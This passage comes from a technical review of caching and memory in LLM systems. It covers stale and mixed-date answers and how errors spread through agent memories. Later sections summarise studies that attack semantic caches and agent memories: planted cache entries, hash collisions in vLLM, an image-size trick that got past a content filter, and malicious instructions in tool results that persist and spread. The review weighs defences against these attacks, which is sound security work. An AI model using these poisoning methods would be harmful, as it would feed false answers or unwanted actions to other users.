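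A notice can also arrive too early. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes an agent that reads a value at time 0 and stores a result based on it at time 2, after another agent has changed the value at time 1. If the source sends its notice at time 1, the cache has no entry to delete yet. The result stored at time 2 is already stale, and the source won't send another notice about that change. The cache can prevent this by checking, before it stores a result, whether any of the values used to produce the result have changed since the agent read them.

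All three methods only stop future use of the entry. Withdrawing the final answers already built on it is a separate task.

### Combining answers from different dates

Decomposition can combine subanswers from different times into an answer that was never true, a problem that a single lookup doesn't have. Suppose a company has 300 workers at its North factory and 200 at its South factory. In May, someone asks about North, and the cache stores 300. On 1 June, the company moves 100 workers from North to South. A week later, someone asks how many people work at the two factories together. The system takes 300 for North from the cache, looks up South and finds 300, and answers 600, although the total was 500 the whole time.

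Both subanswers were true when the system fetched them, but they were never true at the same time. Using an old figure for South as well would have given the correct total, so refreshing only one entry caused the error. A query about which factory is larger would also get a wrong answer, because the mixed figures show a tie that never existed.

The risk is greatest when one event changes both facts. Suppose the system fetched the two subanswers a time *d* apart. Let *u* be the time from the first fetch until that fact next changed, and let *w* be how long the second fact had held its new value when the system fetched it. The two values were never true together if *u* + *w* ≤ *d*. For facts that change independently at rate λ, the probability of this is

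1 − e^(−λ*d*)(1 + λ*d*).

With an average of one change every 30 days and fetches seven days apart, the probability is 2.3%. It rises to 1 − e^(−λ*d*), or 21%, if every change affects both facts at once, as the transfer of workers did.

Database researchers call this kind of mixture read skew. The standard remedy, listed in *TOKI* (2026), is to make every read use the same snapshot of the data. Qiu and Chen (2026), in *Read Boundaries in Agent Memory*, measured the problem in a memory service that collects evidence from several stores. They sent it about 20 requests a second while updating one source three or four times a minute. The service returned conflicting evidence for 1.66% of requests when the updates were spread out and 2.36% when they came in a burst. One response listed Alice as living in Seattle and working at Company X, and also as living in San Francisco and working at Company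 Y. These conflicts arose during brief updates, but cached subanswers can be stored days apart.

Reading everything a second time didn't reliably help. In one controlled test, the second read also returned a conflict in all 20 runs. Qiu and Chen then tried two remedies. One was a lock that stops reads and updates from overlapping. The other was a generation number that changes with each update, so a reader can discard a result if the number changed during the read. Each prevented every conflict in 24,020 requests. During bursts, the 95th-percentile read time was 290 milliseconds longer with generation numbers than with the lock, but updates were 109 milliseconds faster. In a different memory service, a shared snapshot removed the conflict in all ten test pairs but raised the 95th-percentile read time from 19 to 29 milliseconds.

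These remedies only work on stores the system controls, which excludes the web. For web results, a cache can instead record when it fetched each subanswer and fetch related facts again together. In the factory example, one extra lookup would give 200 and 300. The system could also show the fetch times to the model that writes the final answer, but that seems less reliable. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found that even when agents were given explicit information about time, their decisions about whether to look something up again often differed from what people preferred.

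A system could also put the date in the subquestion, as Kang and Li did with the names. The answer to "How many people worked at the North factory on 31 May?" doesn't go stale, and the system can ask about South on the same date. Dated subquestions get fewer hits, though, because a query about 8 June needs a new entry even if nothing has changed.

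## Agent-memory experiments: errors that produce further stored errors

Many AI agents keep a memory of their earlier tasks. When given a new task, the agent searches this memory for similar ones, much as it would search a cache. It then adds the records it finds to the model's prompt as examples or rules, whereas a cache would return the stored result. After working through the new task, the agent stores a record of that task too.

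Looking up a wrong subanswer 50 times still leaves only one wrong entry, but an agent that uses a wrong memory record 50 times may store 50 more records with the same mistake. Each of these later records, or descendants, can then become an example itself.

Much of an agent's memory can be text the model wrote itself. In *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model using the memory program mem0 wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. The program shows the model related old memories while it writes new ones, so "memories are written from memories".

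### Storing everything, or only what passes a check

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* compares several ways of deciding what to store. The researchers used three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, AgentDriver plans a car's path, and the third identifies types of network attack. Each agent started with 100 or 180 records and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, with these success rates:

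| What the agent stores | Hospital records | AgentDriver | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| The same, deleting records with poor results | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Tasks that pass a check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, deleting records with poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

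Two of the three agents did clearly worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. Checking against known answers worked best for all three, but that check represents a careful human reviewer, and few live systems have one for every task.

When a language model approved its new records, the hospital agent added about 1,780 of them but got only about 750 tasks right, so at least 1,000 of the new records were wrong. Surprisingly, its success rate was still nearly double that of the agent that stored nothing new. The model judged only whether each task was complete, so many of the wrong records may still have been useful examples of how to write the code, whereas a wrong subanswer in a cache has no such use.

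The researchers also found that the more closely a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following. This pattern alone doesn't prove that the agent copied the stored output, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

They therefore ran AgentDriver again with the same retrieved examples for each task, but replaced each stored path with the correct one. Success was higher with the correct paths from the start. The gap widened over time when the agent stored everything or relied on the language model's approval. With the strict check, the gap closed by about the 2,000th task. Since the retrieved tasks were the same in both versions, the errors in the stored paths must have caused the difference. But the comparison replaces all the errors at once, so it can't show how many later errors any one of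 them produced.

In another test, the researchers added random noise to the paths in AgentDriver's initial memory and ran the first 500 test cases. Performance dropped rapidly over those cases, even when the agent stored nothing new. This is good evidence that bad examples do harm, but not that errors build up, because a fixed memory can't gain new records derived from the bad ones.

### Deleting records by their results

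The deletion rule in the table removes a record once the agent has retrieved it at least five times and the tasks that used it have gone badly on average. Later tasks therefore test earlier records without extra work. The rule raised success for all three agents with strict checks, but with a language model's judgments it cut the network agent's success from 60.7% to 53.1%, presumably because the judge's mistakes led the agent to delete good records.

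A simpler rule deletes records that the agent has rarely retrieved in recent tasks. With strict checks, this rule cut the hospital agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 without reducing its success rate, so most of the records evidently weren't needed. Using both rules left 248 records and raised the success rate to 42.9%. A smaller memory also has fewer records that could contain errors.

Judging records by their results can still penalize the wrong one. The hospital agent retrieves four records at a time, so a good record can get a poor score because of the other three.

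Agents without access to known answers often grade their own work. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) found that such agents gave their wrong records inflated scores. They also worked out how this affects an agent that prefers high-scoring records. Suppose there are *W* wrong records, which should score 0 but score *b*, and *R* correct records, which score 1. If the chance of retrieving a record is proportional to e^(score/*T*), where a smaller *T* means a stronger preference for high scores, inflation multiplies the share of retrievals that go to wrong records by

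e^(*b*/*T*) (*W* + *R*e^(1/*T*)) / (*W*e^(*b*/*T*) + *R*e^(1/*T*)).

With 100 wrong records, 900 correct ones, *b* = 0.8 and *T* = 0.5, that share rises from 1.5% to 6.9%. It would be 10% if the agent ignored the scores, so even inflated scores help in this example.

On a benchmark of database queries, an agent without memory was right 52.4% of the time and one with self-graded memory 54.0%. Lowering the scores of records that a separate signal marked as doubtful raised the second agent's accuracy to 56.9%. Asadolahi and colleagues also prove that a second grader can't correct the inflation if it only repeats the first grader's errors, and repeated votes by one model are unreliable for the same reason.

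### Errors that return in new rules

Many agents also store rules that a model has drawn from the records. Rules are shorter than records and easier to apply, but the model has to guess which actions mattered and when they would work again. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a benchmark of text-based simulated household tasks. According to one stored rule, a lamp task was finished once the object was beside the lit lamp. The run from which the rule was drawn contradicted it, and an agent that followed the rule failed a task it could solve without memory.

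*More Memory, Worse Agents* distinguishes two things that can happen next. In error propagation, the agent retrieves the bad rule again and repeats the mistake. In error reproduction, the agent acts on the rule, stores a record of its actions, and later derives a new rule from that record with the same mistake in it:

stored rule → actions → stored record → new rule.

The model can write the new rule without having the old one in its input. Mistakes that don't prevent success, such as a pointless extra step, are probably the most likely to return this way, because the record is still labelled a success.

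The proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores records and their outcomes but no rules. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar records and either uses them directly or has a model write temporary guidance from them. The guidance can describe actions that worked, a general plan, or mistakes to avoid. The agent chooses among these options based on how well each worked on similar tasks. It discards the guidance afterwards.

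The researchers tested this on ALFWorld, WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (elementary science experiments). They used three models (Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B) and ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, they froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. The average final success rate across the nine model-benchmark combinations was 59.9% with Anti-Persistence, 53.5% with stored records, 49.0% with stored rules and 49.3% with both records and rules.

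Without any memory, the average was about 41%. Stored rules beat no memory in all nine combinations, so the title overstates the problem, but the rules usually helped less than storing the records they came from.

The 59.9% also reflects more than discarding rules, because the other memory designs had no way to choose a different kind of guidance for each task. A narrower comparison kept the temporary guidance and varied only whether the agent then stored it:

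| Model and benchmark | Success with guidance discarded | Success with guidance stored | Gain from discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% | 28.0 points |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% | 12.3 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% | 6.7 points |

This is much better evidence that storing the guidance did harm, at least for these two models. It doesn't show how much of the harm came from stored errors producing further stored errors, because stored guidance can also mislead an agent directly and take up space in the prompt.

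Another test suggests that the direct effect can be large. Screening newly written rules with GPT-5.5 raised the success of an agent with stored rules on WebShop from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved rules to Anti-Persistence as a fixed set lowered success from 56.0% to 44.0%. No new rules could enter that set, so newly stored descendants can't explain the fall.

The evidence about descendants themselves is weak. The researchers flagged a rule as harmful if test tasks that retrieved it had a success rate at least five percentage points lower than tasks that didn't. They then checked whether rules with a flagged ancestor were flagged more often than other rules. This was true in most of the six combinations they examined, and the largest difference was 55 percentage points. But a good rule about a hard kind of task could be flagged because those tasks often fail, and its descendants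 would probably concern the same hard tasks. These associations therefore can't establish that one bad rule caused another. The published figures also leave out how many rules were in each group.

Stored memory did better in some cases. With Gemma-4-31B on ScienceWorld, storing both rules and records gave 56.3%, against 54.1% for Anti-Persistence. Lee and colleagues also found that stored rules helped, using a memory they built once and never updated. Across eight sets of tasks, average performance was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with stored rules, and 90.2 when the agent could also open the run behind each rule. Wrong rules still caused some failures, but they couldn't affect later rules because none were added. The 7.5-point gain from stored rules was close to the gain of about 8 points in the ten-round experiment, where bad rules could lead to more bad rules. But the two experiments used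 different models and methods, so comparing them can't show how much harm those additional rules do.

### Planted errors and hidden lessons

More direct evidence comes from *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which varied what a model could see while it wrote new lessons. (This is not the Zhang who studied semantic caches.) GPT-5.4 received a stream of grid puzzles with correct solutions and turned each solution into lessons for later puzzles. Final accuracy was 43.2% when the model could rewrite its old lessons, and 50.0% when it could only add new lessons but still saw the old ones. Hiding the old lessons while it wrote new ones raised accuracy to 70.0%, and storing the original solutions without any lessons gave 76.6%.

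The step from 50.0% to 70.0% is the most relevant because the only change was whether earlier lessons could influence later ones. All the solutions were correct, so the faults must have come from the model's own summaries. But the experiment doesn't trace particular errors, and seeing old lessons might do harm in other ways, such as making the model write less about new puzzles.

Newer models had the same problem to a lesser degree. When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory as part of a coding agent, accuracy rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, still above its starting accuracy. Part of any fall from a peak is chance, since the highest of several measurements tends to be high partly by luck, but chance alone seems unlikely to explain a decline in all four models tested.

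Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, tracked single planted errors. In simulated 15-turn conversations, they replaced the assistant's third reply with either a correct statement or a matching false one. They kept only the conversations in which the false statement entered memory, about 120 for each of two small models. They could also plant the error only in memory or let it affect only the user's next question.

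Planted errors faded as the conversation continued. For Qwen2.5-7B, the planted error raised the share of replies containing it by 58 percentage points one turn later but by only 4 points after twelve turns. Some of this decline occurred because the conversation moved on to other subjects, and the error kept coming back for longer when the researchers asked about the false fact directly. How long the error lasted also depended on the type of memory. It gradually disappeared from a memory that a model rewrote after every turn but mostly remained in one that kept each exchange as a separate entry.

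Xiao and colleagues then tried correcting the error a few turns after planting it. Correcting the memory removed 70% of the remaining effect, correcting the conversation removed 28%, and correcting both removed 98%. Correcting the memory alone wasn't enough because the error had also reached the conversation by then. The experiment used invented conversations and small models, and a stronger model might recover better, but it does establish cause and effect for individual errors.

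### What deletion leaves behind

The same difficulty arises when an agent deletes a bad rule. Let *S* be its stored rules, *D* the descendants of the bad rule among them, and *M* the records of past tasks. If the agent deletes a set of rules *X*, what remains is

*S* without *X*, *D* without *X*, and all of *M*.

If *X* contains only the bad rule, deleting *X* leaves every entry derived from that rule in memory. The records of what the agent did while following the rule also remain, and the model can infer the same rule from them again.

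*More Memory, Worse Agents* also splits the chance that a bad rule leads to another stored bad rule into three probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that the model writes a new rule from records made under a bad one, α the chance that the new rule is also bad, and η the chance that the agent stores it. The overall chance is their product, *q*α*η*. With made-up values of 30%, 50% and 80%, it is 12% each time the model writes a rule. An agent can reduce *q* by excluding suspect records, α by using a better model, or η by checking new rules. Anti-Persistence makes η zero, but temporary guidance can still lead to bad actions, and the agent stores those.

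Whether errors multiply depends on *m*, the average number of new bad rules that each bad rule produces over its lifetime. These probabilities don't determine *m*. If *m* stays at 0.5, one bad rule leads on average to a total of 1/(1−0.5), or two, counting itself. If *m* is above 1, the expected number keeps growing until something stops it. None of the experiments estimates *m*, so claims that memory errors inevitably multiply go beyond the evidence.

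*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing memory systems, including mem0, by deleting or correcting a source, or changing a tool that stored results depended on. Afterwards, the systems could still serve 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items, which included cached tool results, summaries and skills. An affected item isn't always wrong, since a summary may barely depend on the fact that changed. But these systems had no procedure for finding the affected items and withdrawing them together.

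Such a procedure needs a dependency record, and many agents don't keep one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, notes that writing a summary without links to its sources loses the information that a later deletion would need to trace what to remove. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests the simplest case, in which a program deletes a record as requested but keeps an earlier summary of it. A model can then recover the deleted information from the summary.

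### Where a subanswer cache behaves like a memory

The deletion results apply almost unchanged to cached subanswers, since correcting a subanswer doesn't remove the stored answers derived from it. Judging subanswers by the outcomes of the queries that used them could also work, if the operator learns which final answers were wrong. But as with the hospital agent, a good subanswer could be blamed for an error caused by a bad one in the same query.

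Experience-following matters less in DeFT-RAG, where an earlier subanswer affects what the system asks next but isn't an example for the model to copy, so the wrong Bardstown entry could remain the only false one. The success rates in the memory experiments therefore can't be used to estimate how many queries a wrong subanswer would spoil. They measure performance with whole memories containing good and bad examples, on tasks that take many actions.

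A cache loses this protection if the model can use stored subanswers as evidence for new ones, or if the system adds its own answers to the documents it searches. Suppose someone asks which whiskey makers have their headquarters in Bardstown. The model could find the false entry for Sazerac, include the company in its list, and store the list under a key that doesn't mention Sazerac. A reviewer who later corrected every entry with Sazerac in its key would miss this list, which could then supply the same false fact to later queries.

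## Attack experiments: planted entries and the defences tested

Any user of a shared semantic cache can try to plant a wrong answer to a popular question, and lists of trending searches make such questions easy to find. The averages for accidental errors therefore don't apply to planted ones. In the earlier example, one entry serves 500 of 1,000 queries and 500 other entries serve one each. An accidental error in a random entry spoils about two answers on average (1,000/501), while a planted error in the popular entry can spoil 500.

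Popularity gives an entry some protection, because a question that many people ask probably has a legitimate entry already. While that entry is there, the attacker's request may match it, and the cache then stores nothing new.

### What a planted entry needs

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, set out four requirements for a successful attack. The attacker's request must get the model to give the false answer, and it must be similar enough to the target question to match it. The resulting cache entry must match the target question more closely than any other stored entry does, and it must stay in the cache long enough to do harm.

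The first two requirements conflict, because text that changes the answer also tends to make the request less similar to the target question, but the conflict was mild in practice. The attack requests had an average similarity to their targets of 0.87 when the attacker knew nothing about the embedding model and 0.94 when the attacker knew which model it was, both above the usual threshold of about 0.8. Raising the threshold to as high as 0.95 made little difference, and going higher would also reject many rewordings of legitimate questions.

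The other two requirements depend on traffic. GPTCache holds 1,000 entries by default and deletes the oldest ones when it is full, so it eventually deletes an honest entry and a planted one can take its place. Alibaba's service deletes entries after 10 seconds by default, which quickly removes a planted entry but also removes the honest entry that was blocking it. The attacker can ask the target question to see which answer comes back, and try again if necessary.

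Wu and colleagues made 500 attempts in each setting, each time with a random target question and 1,000 random queries already in the cache. The attack succeeded 88% of the time on GPTCache with text answers and 81% with generated images. On the cloud services, it succeeded 82% of the time on AWS, 89% on Azure and 87% on Alibaba. In a smaller test on GPTCache, 95.7% of rewordings of the target question also retrieved the planted answer. That figure fell to 70.0% when the attacker had tuned the request to the embedding model, because the tuned requests fitted the exact wording of the target more closely.

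These success rates are probably too high for popular questions, because a busy cache will often include another version of the target query, which a random set of 1,000 queries seldom will. When Wu and colleagues filled the cache with queries closer to the target, the attack succeeded less often. But an attacker can keep trying, and one success may mislead many people.

Existing filters for suspicious requests did badly. Wu and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines the share of flagged requests that are malicious with the share of malicious requests that the filter flags (1 is perfect). Three kinds of filter averaged between 0.37 and 0.53, mainly because the attack requests looked ordinary. Wu and colleagues then tried rejecting stored answers that a language model gives a low probability as a reply to the new question. This raised F1 to 0.87. The check works best on factual questions.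 If someone asks for the best virtual-reality headset, an answer promoting an obscure brand may not get a low probability.

### Why keys that tolerate rewording collide

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, explain the weakness by comparing a semantic key with a hash, a short code computed from a text. In a good cryptographic hash, changing one character of the text unpredictably changes about half the bits of the code, so an attacker looking for a second text with the same code can't tell whether they are getting closer. A semantic key, by contrast, has to be nearly the same for rewordings of a text, so small changes to the text have small effects on the key. An attacker can therefore search by making changes that gradually bring a text's key closer to the target.

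They also prove a lower bound on false hits. Let *h* be the probability that a query matches a particular entry, and *v* the probability that the entry's answer is right for the query. Correct hits can't be more common than queries that the answer suits, so

P(wrong answer | hit) ≥ 1 − *v*/*h*.

If an answer suits 2% of queries and the cache returns it for 3%, at least a third of those hits are wrong. If the cache returns it for only 1%, the lower bound on the share of wrong hits is −1, which any error rate satisfies. The bound is therefore useful only for entries that the cache returns for more queries than they suit, and it doesn't prove that a strict cache is open to attack.

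A semantic key can't resist collisions in the cryptographic sense, because it is designed to make some questions collide. But a cache only needs a weaker property, that questions with different answers don't match. The comparison with hashes doesn't rule this out, although the experiments show that current embedding models are far from achieving it.

For each of 50 ordinary questions, Zhang and colleagues altered an unrelated malicious request until its key matched the question's. About 86% of the questions then retrieved the planted entry. The rate was 80.6% on AWS and 88.3% on Azure. Keeping the embedding model secret gave only partial protection, because requests tuned on one model still matched on another in 50% to 87% of cases. Adding a secret prefix to every text before embedding it cut the hit rate by at most 21 percentage points.

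The damage can be greater when an agent acts on the stored result. In a test with cached tool calls, the attack reduced answer accuracy from 87.0% to 3.2%. Zhang and colleagues also attacked a financial agent that could place trades. The attacker got the agent to store a response that included an order to sell 5,000 shares. When another user asked about market news, the question matched the planted entry and the agent sold that user's shares. This was a single demonstration, so there is no success rate. A rule against storing commands, like ToolCaching's, would have prevented that sale, but it wouldn't stop planted false news from persuading the agent to sell.

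### Collisions in exact-match caches

Exact-match caches can also be vulnerable if their keys are computed carelessly. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026; a different Wu) examined ten programs for running language models or building applications on them. Three of the programs, including LangChain and GPTCache, offer semantic caching. The other seven have prefix caches, which reuse calculations rather than answers.

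Prefix caching leaves the output unchanged only if the key identifies the text correctly. Five of the seven programs were open to collisions because they used fast hash functions not designed to withstand attacks. For one of them, vLLM, a search of about half an hour on two processor cores found a harmful prompt with the same key as a harmless one. The model then used the stored calculations for the harmful prompt when answering other users.

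vLLM also had a problem with images, because it computed their keys from the pixels and ignored the width and height. Wu, Ying and colleagues changed the dimensions of a dog photograph so that the model couldn't recognise the dog. The cache stored "no dog" and then returned that answer for the original photograph, which got it past a filter meant to block pictures of dogs.

These flaws are easy to fix. A cryptographic hash makes colliding prompts practically impossible to find, and including the dimensions in the key gives the two photographs different keys. Developers of six programs confirmed the reported flaws, and vLLM, GPTCache and AIBrix adopted fixes.

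The fix for GPTCache is only partial, because its keys are meant to match different texts. GPTCache now lets operators have a language model review each hit. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, such a review cut the average rate at which planted entries reached users from 66% to 27%. The review delays the first word the user sees by 0.2 to 3 seconds.

### LaCache checks the start of a fresh answer

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaCache*, start from the fact that an attacker can word a request freely but has less control over the answer. To do harm, the planted answer usually has to differ from the one the user should have received. LaCache looks for that difference in four steps:

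1. It searches for a stored query that is similar enough to the new one, as any semantic cache does.
2. If it finds one, a small language model writes the first 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of a fresh answer to the new query.
3. The cache compares the embedding of those tokens with the embedding of the first 20 tokens of the stored answer.
4. If the two are similar enough, it serves the stored answer. Otherwise the main model answers the query, keeping any of the draft tokens that it accepts.

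In the main tests, 79% to 95% of planted entries reached the target question without this check, and at most 4% did with it. These figures count only attacks that had got the model to produce the planted answer. The most successful variant, which supplied false background information, got through 14% of the time. In the same comparison, Wu and colleagues' check let through 41% to 72% of planted entries, because the attacker had tuned the requests to read fluently.

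LaCache also rejected some legitimate matches. With the default models, it served cached answers for 93% of legitimate rewordings, compared with 100% without the check. The check took 50 to 109 milliseconds per query, depending on how the draft was produced. Liang and colleagues estimate that LaCache keeps 73% to 97% of the computing savings of an unprotected cache.

They also prove that the check catches an attack with high probability, provided that the planted answer is far enough from the true one in embedding space and the difference shows in the opening tokens. Attackers can evade the check by making the planted answer begin correctly, so that the second condition fails. This worked in 17.0% of attempts, although in most of those cases the user would have seen the true answer before the false content.

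The first condition is a bigger problem for factual answers. "The tallest mountain in the Alps is the Matterhorn" has nearly the same wording as the correct sentence about Mont Blanc. Liang and colleagues exclude such subtle misinformation from their guarantee and argue that an attacker gains little from it. That seems doubtful for a cache of subanswers, where one wrong city can cause errors in a whole chain of later steps.

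LaCache is also a poor fit for short answers. DeFT-RAG's subanswers are a few words long, so 20 tokens would usually be a complete new answer. If the small model needed retrieved passages to write it, the system would have to repeat the search that the cache was meant to avoid.

### Deletion gain checks the stored question

The filter in *Similarity Is Not Validity* examines the request that created the entry. If it deletes the text the attacker added to produce the false answer, the remaining text should be more similar to the plain question than the full request was.

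Since the filter doesn't know where the extra text is, it tries many deletions. When the cache stores an entry, it divides the key into four equal parts and also into two-word pieces, then embeds every run of neighbouring pieces. When a new query *q* matches the key *k*, the filter calculates the deletion gain,

DG(*k*, *q*) = max over *s* of cos(*E*(*s*), *E*(*q*)) − cos(*E*(*k*), *E*(*q*)),

where *s* stands for each shortened version of the key. Suppose a poisoned key has a similarity of 0.90 to the plain question and its best shortened version has 0.97. The deletion gain is then 0.07. Shortening an honest rewording usually removes something the question needs, so the gain is close to zero or negative.

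Harmless additions such as "please answer briefly" also produce a deletion gain, so the filter also runs an answer check, which tests whether the deleted text influenced the stored answer. This check is positive if the deletion makes the key noticeably less similar to the answer, or if a deleted word appears in the answer but not in the new query. In the Matterhorn example, the extra text and the answer would probably both mention the Matterhorn. The filter rejects a hit only if both tests are positive. On honest keys with harmless instructions added, deletion gain alone rejected 48% to 94% of valid hits, while the two tests together rejected 6% to 13%.

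The researchers compared several defences on about 800 planted entries of each of three kinds, with every defence set to reject about 5% of valid hits. The table gives the share of planted entries that each one blocked:

| Defence | Unrelated malicious request | Question with a wrong answer added | Fluent question that steers towards a wrong answer | Added time per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter similarity threshold | 95.5% | 37.2% | 24.0% | None |
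| LaCache | 100% | 36.8% | 39.3% | 108.5 ms |
| Language model as judge | 100% | 69.5% | 72.3% | 4,440 ms |
| Deletion gain and answer check | 98.2% | 95.6% | 82.0% | 0.02 ms |

LaCache did far worse on planted wrong answers in this comparison than in Liang and colleagues' own tests. This is probably because their planted answers included refusals, advertisements and malicious links, which look very different from a true answer, while the ones used here were wrong facts.

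So LaCache would miss most planted answers that are plausible and on topic, and deletion gain would catch most of them. Many of the entries that deletion gain missed were harmless, because they weren't retrieved for the target question or their answers weren't false. The share of fluent attacks that gave a user a false answer fell from 30.0% without a defence to 0.6% with deletion gain. The researchers designed these attacks themselves, so an independent test would be valuable. They did also test attackers who knew about the filter, and the most effective of these succeeded 8.7% of the time, down from 58.7% without a defence.

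The filter assumes that the model answers every plain rewording of the target question correctly. If the model gets a popular question wrong by itself, an attacker can ask that question, and the stored request will contain no extra text for the filter to find. The filter also assumes that the key contains everything the attacker wrote.

### A clean key with a false source

The assumption about the key often won't hold for stored subanswers. In DeFT-RAG, the language model writes the key, and an attacker who can edit a retrieved passage could cause the system to store Bardstown as the city where Sazerac has its headquarters. The key would be an ordinary question, so deletion gain would not flag it. LaCache would compare the stored answer with a fresh one, but the two would match if the fresh answer came from the same passage.

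Decomposition might make the attack through user requests harder, though. If a system answers each subquestion in a separate prompt, as in Ought's workspaces, extra text in the user's original request can't directly affect the answer. It could still affect how the model words the subquestion, which is another reason to store only subquestions that name everything they ask about.

None of these experiments used a cache of subanswers, so nobody knows how often either route would work. Experiments on agent memories provide the closest evidence, because attackers can reach those memories through the documents and tool results an agent reads.

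### How planted memories last and spread

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases. Each case puts false or malicious content into something an agent reads during a task, such as an email or a web page, then checks whether the agent stored it and whether it affected a later session.

The results differed greatly between two agents running on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw stored the planted content in 34% of cases and HERMES in 67%. Once stored, it influenced a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides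 to.

Filters built to detect malicious instructions missed much of the planted content. The best one, PromptArmor, flagged 84% of the attacks that contained obvious signs, such as commands to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work. Retraining three of the filters on memory attacks helped two somewhat and made PromptArmor slightly worse. A filter that checks only the text has little basis for telling a false statement about company policy from a true one, because the two look much alike.

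Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted content for longer in *MemoryDojo*. They ran agents through 155 sequences of tasks, planted one malicious instruction in a tool result near the start, and let the agent continue with ordinary work. They compared five memory systems using the model GPT-5.6-Luna. On sequences that stayed within one type of work, such as banking or travel, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 8% to 21% of later tasks. This rose to between 9% and 46% after they tuned the instruction to each memory system.

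MemoryDojo also distinguishes the original planted entries from later ones that picked up the same content. With untuned instructions, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved at least one of these later entries. With tuned instructions, 37% to 63% did. Deleting only the original entries at the end would therefore leave the attacker's content in many of the entries the agent had been retrieving. This is better evidence of spread than the earlier memory experiments gave, because it identifies the entries involved, but it doesn't show how many new bad entries each old one produces.

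Legitimate entries already in memory made the attack less effective. When the agent's memory held about 50 ordinary conversations and its work covered several types of task, the attacker's instruction succeeded in 0% to 5.3% of later tasks. Many other entries could take the planted entry's place in the prompt. In a subanswer cache, other entries would be less likely to displace it, because a lookup returns one entry and a query with exactly the same wording would always find the planted one.

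### Records that look harmless one at a time

A system can check each record before storing it, but some harm only appears when the system combines several records. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,227 cases of three types. In the simplest type, one record makes a plainly false claim, such as that a company's software now runs at an address belonging to the attacker. In the second type, the attacker spreads the claim over several records, writing in one that there are two addresses, in another that the newer one is faster, and in a third what the newer address is. In the third type, a record has no effect until a particular situation arises, as with an instruction that applies only to month-end financial reports.

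Gao and colleagues ran the cases on ten models, including GPT-5, and measured how often the agent behaved as the attacker intended:

| Defence | One false record | Several records combined | Record that waits for a situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before storage | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Lower priority for unreliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
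| Several defences together | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check removed about nine tenths of the harm from single false records but only a little over half from attacks that combined records. Each record in a combined attack may be plausible, and some may even be true. A check that examines records one at a time can't account for which ones the agent will later retrieve together. Rejecting every record that could contribute to a harmful combination would mean rejecting a great many useful ones.

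For a combined attack to work, the agent also has to retrieve all the parts together. With checks before storage, 38.6% of combined attacks got past the checks but failed because the agent didn't retrieve every part. When it did retrieve them all, 83.6% of the attacks caused harm. Losing one part can be enough to break the attack, which explains why giving less weight to unreliable sources worked so well on combined attacks.

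Decomposed queries might lose some of that protection. An agent's memory search may miss one of the planted memories, but a decomposition system looks up every fact it needs and then combines them. A planted set of subanswers could therefore work more reliably than a planted set of memories, if the attacker can predict how the system will split the question. Subanswers that nobody planted can also mislead when combined, even if each one is true, as the factory figures from different dates did. To catch either problem, a system would have to check the whole set of subanswers just before it writes the final answer.

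Checking entries again at retrieval adds work to every query, but checking only at storage leaves too much undetected. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, also recommend checking at both points. Their attack used ordinary-looking messages to plant memories, which agents stored about 98% of the time and later acted on about 60% of the time. Their defence uses rules to limit what an agent may save and screens memories on retrieval, and it greatly reduced the attack's success.

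### Separate caches and the reuse they give up

Giving each user a separate cache prevents one user from planting an entry for another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe this as adding the user's identity to the key, so that two requests can match only if they come from the same user. This works however the attacker words the request, which no similarity check can guarantee.

Giving each user a separate cache reduces reuse. Wu, Wang and colleagues consider this isolation impractical for semantic caches because individual users rarely ask similar questions twice. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) measured the loss for prefix caches, where response times could reveal other people's prompts. Separate caches had lower hit rates than a shared one, and their hit rate fell to zero in a workload where users asked questions similar to one another's but never repeated their own.

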